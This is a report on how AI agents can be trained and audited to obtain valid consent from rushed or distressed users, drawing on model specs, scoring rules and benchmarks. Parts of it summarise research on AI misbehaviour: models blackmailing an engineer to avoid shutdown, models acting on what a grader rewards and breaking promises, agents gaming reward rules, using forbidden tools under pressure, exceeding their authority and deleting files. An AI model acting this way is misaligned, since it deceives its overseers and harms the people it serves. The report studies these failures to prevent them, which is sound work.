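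Machine unlearning aims to remove that influence with less computation. One method, SISA, splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it. With 20 equal parts, that takes at most about a twentieth of the original computation. But the developer must split the data before training begins, and Javed and colleagues say that such methods are difficult to apply at scale.

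An honest request for training data should explain the limit on withdrawing consent: "You can change your mind until we start training on 1 March. After that we can delete the recording, but we may not be able to remove what the model learned." If someone withdraws later, the deployer should say whether it has only deleted the recording or also removed what the model learned.

According to OpenAI's help page, when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may by default use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, and only the parent can change that setting while the accounts are linked. The page lists no exception for conversations that set off an alert. A sensible default would leave those conversations out until the teenager is well enough to be asked.

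Data that a company keeps may also end up with someone else. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, is bankrupt. Its models, training data and users' private conversations are for sale, according to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). One of its chatbots had told a user that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission", according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

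As of 2 December 2026, an anonymous bidder was offering $10 million for Character.AI and nearly all its consumer data, including chats from more than 21 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). A court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale, and 42 state attorneys general have objected. Brinsa reports that the bid depends on transferring the records without asking users again. A buyer who wants to use what people said in distress for a new purpose should have to ask them first, and should get no data from anyone who doesn't reply.

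## Training a model to ask well

Ordinary software can enforce some rules about consent, for example by blocking a purchase until the user presses a button. But developers have to train the model behind an AI agent to word its requests well and to handle situations that nobody anticipated.

### What developers already ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec that October.

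Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to check before serious actions. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid long waits for an answer where it can, for example by making its choices reversible. But it also says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since rewritten, called for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. The new version, which Mowshowitz (2026) compares with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, says the model should also check when it expects that users might not endorse their own request on reflection.

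The rewrite also demoted the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from root level, where users and developers couldn't change it, to a user-level default. Users or developers could explicitly override such defaults in the 2025 version, and Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally the same. An airline that profits when passengers buy may therefore be able to switch the rule off in an assistant it builds on OpenAI's model.

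Anthropic forbids Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, even if the deployer wants it to. OpenAI's updated Model Spec includes honesty as a general value, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that claimed to be human would violate that value. Neither principle alone requires an AI to disclose that it is an AI at the start of a call, as EU and Texas law do.

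Anthropic's rule is that Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, regardless of the deployer's instructions. OpenAI promises easy access to safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, but only encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's rule is therefore firmer for a frightened passenger using an airline's app.

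Claude must not manipulate users with false urgency, and it should be sceptical when others appeal to urgency to get it to act. OpenAI's 2025 text barred models from letting a lower-ranking message change how they interpret higher-ranking rules, even if the message makes a moral appeal. These rules help against a fraudster who says that lives depend on an immediate payment, but they are less useful when the user really is in a hurry.

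OpenAI comes closest to that problem in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, which says the model should consider how the user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given "an opportunity to think more deliberately". The example is an angry email, which can wait until morning, unlike the traveller's two seats. Anthropic lists people's vulnerability and consent among the things Claude should weigh when an action might do harm, but gives no test for whether a frightened person's yes is good enough.

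A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 such rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those models are now old, but the method is a fair minimum standard, since each developer's models were judged by that developer's own models.

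### From a rule to training examples

A developer could begin with a principle like this: "Before spending money the user can't get back, ask. Name the price and the main thing they would give up, because a hurried person answers based on the first facts they hear. If they don't answer, don't buy." This rule covers only money, but a model that has learned the reason for asking, which is that the purchase can't be undone, has some basis for also asking before it sends a passport number to a new airline, since that is hard to take back too.

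The developer then needs scenarios that differ in one respect at a time. Mowshowitz criticises many examples in the new Model Spec because several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Matched scenarios avoid this problem. In the first row below, the traveller has fifty minutes to decide on two non-refundable seats for $900, and each later row changes one fact.

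| Scenario | What has changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two seats, $900, non-refundable, fifty minutes left | Nothing | Ask in about ten seconds |
| The flight leaves next week | Urgency | Ask, with more detail and time to think |
| The change costs $9 in total | Stakes | Pay if she has allowed small fees, and tell her |
| The airline will hold the seats free for half an hour | Reversibility | Place the hold and tell her |

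Without such pairs, a model may learn the wrong lesson from correct examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was trained to collect a coin always placed at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. Similarly, if every urgent scenario in the training set also involves a large sum, a model could learn to ask whenever it sees the word "airport" rather than when the sum is large, and then interrupt people about free holds.

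Next, another language model plays the traveller. It gets a description, hidden from the agent, of what she wants, what she already knows and how she is feeling. A hurried user might take in only part of a message, so the program could pass on only the first twenty words. Telling the model to be inattentive may not work well, because it would still receive every word. With the message cut short, if the agent left the lost morning seats to its last sentence, the simulated traveller would say yes without having read about them.

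A frightened user could say yes to anything that seems to end the conversation. A confused one could contradict herself, so that the agent's best move is to find a human. The set also needs calm people in urgent settings, or the agent may learn to treat everyone at an airport as if they were panicking. (How closely simulated users resemble real ones is a problem for testing as well.)

The agent produces several responses to each scenario, and graders score them. People whose jobs involve seeking consent from people under stress, such as triage nurses and airline staff, could grade a sample, and a grading model could apply their standards to the rest. Unlike the agent, the graders see the private description, so they know whether the traveller wanted the seats.

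Developers can use the graded responses in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the best ones. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many responses, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Supervised fine-tuning is a quick way to teach the form of a ten-second request. Reinforcement learning is better suited to a whole exchange, in which the agent places a hold, asks, hears a muddled answer and decides whether to ask again. But it also trains the model to do whatever scores well, including things its designers didn't intend.

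### A sample scoring rule

The points below are invented, though the first two keep the earlier ratio between a $300 benefit and a $900 loss.

| What the grader finds | Points |
|---|---:|
| The user, later calm and fully informed, endorses the purchase | +10 |
| The user, later calm and fully informed, regrets it | −30 |
| The agent bought without permission | −50 |
| The agent asked a question | −1 each |
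| The request hid the main reason to refuse, or pressed for a yes | −20 |

If an agent buys without permission and the traveller is delighted afterwards, the agent still loses 50 points, for a total of −40. Without this penalty, the scoring rule would reward it for correctly guessing what she wants.

An agent might try to game the rule by asking about everything. Suppose a journey involves twelve trivial choices and one purchase that needs permission, and the agent fails to recognise the purchase 10% of the time. An agent that asks about all thirteen loses 13 points. One that asks only when it seems necessary loses 5.9 on average, mostly from the occasional unauthorised purchase, so the rule favours selective questions. But if the penalty were only a quarter of a point per question, asking about everything would lose 3.25 points and asking selectively about 5.2, so training would produce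 an agent that asks about everything. The two strategies lose the same number of points when the penalty is about 0.4 points per question.

The agent might still avoid the penalty by packing thirteen questions into one long message. Penalizing it for each second of the user's time would prevent this. The simulated user should also become more likely to approve by reflex after many questions, as real users do, so that needless questions lead to a worse outcome in the later purchase.

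A model can also game the score by phrasing requests to win a yes. Suppose 800 of 1,000 simulated travellers want the seats. With plain wording, 95% of those 800 say yes, and so do 40% of the other 200. With slanted wording, the figures rise to 99% and 80%.

| Scoring method | Plain wording | Slanted wording |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 points for every yes | 8,400 | 9,520 |
| +10 if endorsed later, −30 if regretted | 5,200 | 3,120 |

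If a developer rewarded the agent for each yes, the agent would learn to slant its requests. Scoring the person's later judgement instead makes fair requests score higher than slanted ones, even if the grader never notices the slant and so never applies the 20-point penalty.

The rule also needs an exception for emergencies, since an agent shouldn't lose points for sending an ambulance to a caller who has stopped answering. The scenario's author should decide in advance what counts as an emergency, based on what the agent could have known at the time. If the agent decides, it can avoid the 50-point penalty by calling a missed flight an emergency. An agent that sends help to a silent caller has acted correctly even if the caller turns out to have dropped his phone. An agent that does nothing while a caller is dying should lose far more than 50 points, or training will make it too hesitant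 to act.

An agent could also game the score by having a second agent make the purchase. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's new Spec prohibits its model from getting around restrictions by delegating. The score should treat a delegated purchase like any other.

### Why a later judgement is a better target

An immediate yes is easy to record, but it reflects hurry, fear and wording as well as what the person wants. The same problem has already affected a widely used chatbot. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy recounts that OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said afterwards that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the model's flattery. Most of those users had time to reconsider, unlike someone rushing to an airport gate.

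*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, looked for cases where people might be handing over decisions that depend on their own values. Users rated conversations with more potential for this more highly. The study counts vulnerability as an amplifying factor, which makes such harm more likely but is not itself a harm. High ratings from vulnerable people are therefore poor evidence that an assistant respected their choices.

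The next day, when the traveller has slept and the agent is no longer waiting for an answer, she can read the fare rules and say whether the request left out anything she would have wanted to know. But the outcome may bias her judgement. She may regret a sensible purchase because the plane was diverted, or forgive a misleading request because the airline upgraded her. The follow-up questions should therefore cover the request before the outcome, with an instruction to judge the request by what anyone could have known at the time.

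Collecting these judgements takes a lot of work. *Who's in Charge?* relies on conversation records, which seldom show what users did next, so it cannot show how often people later regretted a decision. To find out, a developer would have to contact people again, with their permission, and many wouldn't reply. At the 36% participation rate of the P-CARE interviews about emergency trials, a developer would have to approach about 28,000 people to collect 10,000 judgements.

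A developer could instead collect a few thousand judgements and train a reward model to predict the rest. This is cheaper, but a model in training may learn to use wording that the reward model scores highly and real people don't like, so the developer would need to collect new judgements from time to time.

Using later judgements also carries a risk, because an agent that becomes good at predicting what the traveller will think tomorrow might start acting on the prediction. OpenAI warns in its new Spec that the model must not treat its prediction of what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The separate penalty for unauthorised purchases guards against this.

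### Lessons from clarifying questions

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) argue that models guess too readily because raters usually judge a single reply, and a guess looks more useful than a question. They simulated the next turns of the conversation and had the reply judged by how that conversation turned out. Models trained this way were better at finding out which meaning of an ambiguous question the user intended.

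Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea in *CollabLLM*. They simulated conversations to estimate how much each reply would help in the long run, and used reinforcement learning to reward the model accordingly. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. So a model can learn that asking a question now is worth the delay, and training with simulated users can benefit real ones.

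Neither experiment concerned consent. An agent trained only to ask clarifying questions might ask which airport a traveller prefers and then spend $900 without asking permission. The studies rewarded satisfaction or a correct final answer, and neither tested people who were frightened or about to miss a flight.

### Whether the training carries over to new situations

Training a model to ask for consent well in airline bookings is of limited use if it doesn't also ask well in a hospital. The main experiments on whether such training generalises studied other kinds of behaviour, so they apply to consent only by analogy.

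In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked with older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

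Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma matched the best result from the direct method, even though the data was quite different and contained about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of bad behaviour rose to 19%.

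For consent, the equivalent would be conversations in which a hospital clerk, for example, asks how to get a signature from a patient in pain, and the model explains why a quick signature is worth little and suggests a better way to ask. A developer could combine these conversations with direct practice at making requests. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, and fitting a request into ten seconds may be one. Recognising that a situation calls for consent is a much broader problem, so the reasons are likely to matter more there.

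Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced blackmail in their tests from 65% to 19%. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the model it tested scored about the same in realistic chat and agent tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their findings don't contradict each other. Still, the difference in results makes it risky to rely on documents alone, without examples of the model asking someone.

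Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is summarizing experience at Anthropic and gives no measured rate, but the summary covers newer models than the company's more hopeful results from seven months earlier. A deployer should therefore not assume that an agent trained to ask before buying flights will also ask before cancelling a hotel.

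Better benchmarks can help with failures that are easy to measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models and improved their scores on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure. One was violating people's privacy, which is closely related to using someone's data without consent. But the training was meant to improve those benchmarks, and Kutasov and colleagues found that gains on targeted benchmarks can leave broader behaviour almost unchanged.

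### When a model learns to please its grader

A model can also produce good requests for the wrong reason, such as to please its grader. Højmark and colleagues tested whether models act on what they believe their grader wants. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and the users or developers preferred the opposite. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. If each copy then wrote code in the style its supposed grader preferred, the model was probably seeking reward.

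Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions generally sided with the grader more than early ones did. The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Whether the late version kept its promise depended far more on what it thought the grader rewarded than it did for the early version. As a check, they measured a different model that other researchers had trained to cheat for reward. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

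None of these tests involved consent, and this run left out the safety training that a finished product goes through. But promise-keeping is a close analogy, because permission is also a limit that someone else has set on what the agent may do. An agent that inferred its grader rewarded completed bookings might press a hurried traveller for a yes, regardless of its written principles. One that inferred its grader rewarded caution might ask carefully in training, then stop being careful once it believed nobody was scoring it.

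In its new Spec, OpenAI addresses part of this by telling the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that mainly pursues a high score may learn to follow that rule only when it expects a grader to check. Developers can make this less likely by varying the graders as well as the scenarios, and by measuring how often versions saved during training do what they expect the grader to reward. If a later version does this more often than an earlier one, the developer should revise the scoring rule before training further.

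## Testing and auditing the behaviour

A model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may ask for consent well in training but badly with a rushed traveller at an airport. Developers therefore need tests that the model did not train on, and deployers need to check how it behaves with real people. Both need more than one measure, because an agent can improve on one by getting worse on another. For example, an agent that asks about everything never misses a request it should have made, but it also asks many unnecessary questions.

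### What to measure

| Measure | What to count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Needed requests | Actions needing consent for which the agent asked first | Slanted or confusing wording |
| Needless requests | Questions per task that the person had already settled | How disruptive each question was |
| AI disclosure | Conversations in which the AI said what it was before asking for a decision or information | People who didn't hear it |
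| Alternatives | Requests naming an alternative the person could still take in time | Alternatives that fail in practice |
| Refusals | Refusals after which the agent neither acted nor asked again without a new reason | People who wanted to refuse but said yes |
| Time | Seconds from the start of the request to the answer | Time spent undoing a mistake |
| Comprehension | People who can say what they would give up | Facts the tester didn't ask about |
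| Later regret | People who, once calm and informed, wish they had answered differently | People who don't reply |

A tester needs a standard for separating needed requests from needless ones. Yan asked participants beforehand how an assistant should handle specific actions, such as paying a small fee needed for a task they had requested or buying an optional add-on they hadn't requested. A tester could use each person's answers to label the requests.

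The tester also needs a rule for what counts as permission. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), "go ahead" authorises what the agent has just proposed, but nothing it did earlier. Silence, an enthusiastic question, or an earlier approval for different work doesn't count.

Testers should also check whether the agent tells the user about reversible actions it took without asking, such as placing a free hold. In one set of tests in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), 11 of the 12 agents that took a reversible action told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

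### Why a high yes rate proves nothing

Suppose two agents each ask 1,000 people to approve a purchase, and each gets 900 approvals. All 900 people who approved the first agent's request wanted the purchase. The second agent has the same approval rate, but 400 of its approvals came from people who didn't want the purchase.

An agent can also raise its yes rate by asking more questions about trivial matters. It is more useful to measure how many people refuse when they should, which requires knowing beforehand what those people want. One method is to plant a request that everyone should refuse, as Anthropic did when it put a dangerous command into testers' coding sessions. Another is to ask people what they want while they are calm, then check whether they give the same answer when rushed.

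### Running each scenario twice

A tester can find out whether urgency makes an agent ask for consent less often by writing new scenarios and running each in a calm and an urgent version. Only the deadline changes, so if the agent should ask in one, it should ask in the other.

Suppose a model asks for consent in 92 of 100 calm runs and 78 of 100 urgent ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.92 × 0.08/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100), or about 5 points. The 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) is roughly 4 to 24 points. Urgency therefore probably makes this model ask less often, but the effect could be small or very large.

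That calculation ignores the pairing. Suppose the model asked in both versions of 75 scenarios, in only the calm version of 17, in only the urgent version of 3, and in neither version of 5. The McNemar test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 20 scenarios in which the model asked in one version but not the other. If urgency made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 3 would occur about 0.3% of the time. Accounting for the pairing also narrows the interval for the gap to about 6 to 22 points.

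Repeating a few scenarios many times gives less information than running the same number of different scenarios. If the 100 calm and 100 urgent runs came from 20 scenarios run five times each, and results from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, each set of 100 would be worth about 33 independent runs. If the analysis also ignored the pairing, the interval would be about −3 to 31 points, which includes no effect. The tester should write more scenarios instead of repeating the same ones.

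A gap of zero isn't enough to pass, since an agent that never asks also has no gap. The set should include scenarios in which the agent ought to act without asking, so that an agent can't do well by always asking.

Rare failures take far more runs to rule out. An agent that buys without permission in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without doing so. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 1%, or 10,000 unauthorised purchases in a million bookings. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

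### Benchmarks of when agents ask

No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to test whether an AI obtains valid consent from hurried or distressed people. The nearest, *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), tested 17 open-weight models as booking agents in 151 situations, each with a control version and nine variants that each changed one thing. The user instructed the agent to ask before sharing two named personal details or spending above a limit.

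Models asked between 6% and 82% of the required questions. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, asked only 0.03 needless questions per task, and models that served the user better generally asked fewer needless questions. An agent can therefore ask when it matters without asking constantly. But across all models, agents shared a detail without the required consultation in 22% of control runs.

One variant of the benchmark gave a more expensive option a scarcity warning and a countdown, which raised bookings of that option from 11% to 14%. This tests whether an agent resists pressure from a website. The user is a program that always answers correctly and never gets tired, so the benchmark can't measure whether a hurried person gave informed consent.

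In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios and compared their decisions with those of three computer science students. The models acted in 20% to 59% of cases where most of the students would have held back. They held back in 19% to 29% of cases where most of the students would have acted. The students often disagreed, so these figures are not precise error rates.

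DelegationBench also shows that testers should make the agent carry out the task. All ten models asked the user less often when they had to act than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but a model's answers to questions about consent are evidently a poor guide to its behaviour.

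Agreement with human judges can also be misleading. A simple keyword rule agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did. But in 48 matched pairs of cases that differed from each other in one important feature, such as whether the action could be undone, the rule's decision changed in only 9. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit rules, each scored at least 97% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases for acting and cases for asking. Deployers should therefore write down their consent rules, and testers should focus on cases the rules don't settle.

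When given the fixed reply "Yes, go ahead with that action", the agent took the action 97.5% of the time after simply asking for permission, compared with 33.3% after asking about timing. A test of consent should therefore check whether a plain yes to the agent's question would have a clear meaning.

Pochampally also describes AuthorizationBench, which turns 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and those that asked first exceeded it less often. In a more extreme example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction went from archiving one file to permanently deleting a whole folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything without checking, including the archive it had just made.

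### Benchmarks of rule-breaking under pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pressure makes AI agents break rules. Each agent had a permitted tool that always failed and a forbidden tool that would complete the task. If it didn't use the forbidden tool, it received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool an average of 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time with it. Under pressure, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

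These figures cover six kinds of pressure, including time, financial losses and threats to replace the agent, so they don't isolate the effect of a deadline. Agents in the pressured runs also had many more turns in which to break the rule, which may explain part of the increase. The scenarios concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves, and the models are now out of date. For testing consent, the useful idea is to make the permitted route fail, for example by having the traveller not answer, and see what the agent does.

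*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) tests urgency separately from other pressures, such as appeals to authority and empathy. It reports that models that completed their tasks under pressure often followed the rules much less. A tester who looked only at completed bookings would miss this.

A newer benchmark, *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), studies pressure to finish a task. It gave 12 open models workplace tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In half of the runs with a rule, the software prompted the agent not to stop until the task was done, and prompted it again if it stopped early.

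| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with pressure |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents under pressure broke the document's rule, it was rarely because they hadn't seen it. In 98.3% of these violations, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool. An airline that keeps its refund and consent rules in a policy manual should therefore test its agent with the rules in the manual, because putting them in the user's request could make the agent look much safer than it is.

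### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether chatbots leave people in control of their decisions. It has 500 simulated messages for each of six behaviours, and a language model scores the replies. In one set, the user asks the chatbot to make an important life decision for them and gives a reason, such as being stressed. The chatbot scores well if it leaves the decision to the user.

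The average score for deferring such decisions was 39.2% across 25 models. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. A typical reply expressed some hesitation and then recommended what to do. On a separate test of asking clarifying questions, the average was 24.2%, but four of the newest models scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

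The scoring model agreed with the average human rating better than individual raters did, although the raters agreed only weakly with each other. The test is a single exchange, so it can't show whether an agent accepts a refusal or asks again, and DarkBench doesn't test for nagging either. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target. A traveller who asks her agent to choose between two similar seats probably wants an answer, and handing the choice back wouldn't help her.

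### How well simulated users match real ones

Many benchmarks that involve conversation simulate the user, because testing with people is slow and expensive. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and showed too little frustration.

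The people in that study were also playing a role, so the study couldn't show how people decide when the outcome matters to them. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points, Chen gave a language model the conversation so far and had it write the customer's next message.

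The simulated customers resembled the real customers who eventually bought. But among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest didn't solve the problem, because the model then made simulated buyers too reluctant. An agent that pressures people could therefore look harmless in simulation, because simulated users seldom refuse when they should.

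Simulated users are also a poor guide to how long people take to answer. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), a study of AI helpers in virtual worlds, simulated users replied within ten simulation steps 79% of the time, compared with 2% for people. A tester can time how long the agent's request takes to say, but needs real people to measure response times.

In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and gave the best simulator 4.6 out of 5 for authenticity. But a convincing conversation doesn't show that a simulated person would make the same choices as a real one.

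A paired test avoids some of these problems, because an error that is the same in the calm and urgent versions cancels out. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites research in which people and simulations of the same people responded similarly to changes, though other studies found large differences in behaviour. But the errors may not cancel when people are stressed. Suppose 60% of real people refuse an unwanted purchase when calm and 20% when hurried, while 40% of simulated users refuse in both cases. The simulation would show no effect of hurry, when the real effect was 40 percentage points.

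Simulated users are most useful for checking what the agent does before anyone answers, such as disclosing that it is an AI or naming an alternative. Testing whether people understand a request, refuse it or regret their answer requires real participants.

### Studying people under stress

Researchers can test how an AI seeks consent under stress by adding it to the drills that airports and emergency services already run. Volunteers would agree beforehand to a stressful exercise involving an AI and could stop at any time, but they wouldn't know when the AI would make a request. A drill can reproduce noise, haste and bad phone lines, but everyone knows that nobody is really hurt, and researchers can't ethically make a volunteer believe that her father has collapsed.

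A laboratory study can put people's own money at stake. Volunteers could earn $20 and, while calm, say which small purchases they would and wouldn't want. They would return another day to deal with an AI booking agent, half of them under a short deadline or after a mild stressor, such as difficult arithmetic in front of a panel of judges. The agent would offer everyone some purchases they had said they didn't want, and the researchers would refund any they accepted.

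If 60% of calm people refused an unwanted purchase, a study would need about 97 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40% under stress. An ethics committee should approve the stressor, and researchers should exclude people whose health makes it risky. Afterwards, they should explain what they were testing, so that participants don't feel foolish for having said yes.

Interviewing people after a real event adds no stress during it. The P-CARE interviews with heart attack and stroke patients are a good model for the questions, but researchers should talk to people sooner and include those who refused. People are more likely to complain to an interviewer who doesn't work for the deployer. With permission, the interviewer can compare what someone remembers with the recording, because forgetting a clear warning and never hearing it require different remedies.

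### Auditing a system in use

An auditor can start with a random sample of calls to estimate how often known problems occur. A second sample should focus on calls that are more likely to have gone wrong, such as refusals, very short calls and calls where someone asked for a human. The auditor should report the two samples separately, or the second will make failures look more common than they are.

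Auditors who rely on recordings can miss the most important mistake, because a caller who mistakenly says yes and hangs up sounds just like one who was right. To find such errors, they would have to compare the calls with later incident reports or ring some callers back. OPCD's review of its AI's first three months reported no errors. If it covered about 3,500 calls, that would normally suggest an error rate below roughly 0.1%, but the review could have missed callers who said yes by mistake. Seattle has a similar problem because it lacks data on what happened to the callers it transferred.

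Test callers are useful because the auditor knows what each one wants. One caller could refuse an offer to see whether the agent asks again. Others could stay silent, ask whether they are speaking to a person, or say yes before hearing the price. On an emergency line, test callers should use a separate copy of the system so that they don't delay anyone who needs help. Auditors can then make a few supervised calls to the real line at quiet times to check that the transfer to a human works.

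Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how often those problems happen. People can't complain about an AI they didn't notice, and a mild dark pattern may not annoy them. A fall in complaints may only mean that the complaint form has become harder to find.

### Who the system fails

An average can hide poor treatment of a smaller group. Suppose 97% of 900 callers understand a request, but only 77% of another 100 callers with a particular accent do. The overall figure is still 95%. Because the smaller group has only 100 people, its true rate could be from about 69% to 85%, so the auditor should sample more callers with that accent.

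*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found such differences even in typed conversations with a shopping agent. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second rate is based on only 22 people. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so current gaps may be smaller.

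Simulated users were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between the agent's success with simulated users and with real users was 20.3 points for this group, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who tests only with simulated users could therefore miss a failure in the group that experiences it most.

On the phone, speech recognition errors can add to these differences. An auditor should recruit test callers with different accents and first languages instead of using software to guess callers' accents from their voices. They should include people who stammer or use a speech device, because a system that waits only a few seconds may treat a pause as no answer. Deaf people may contact the service by text or through a relay operator, so an audit that samples only ordinary voice calls would leave them out.
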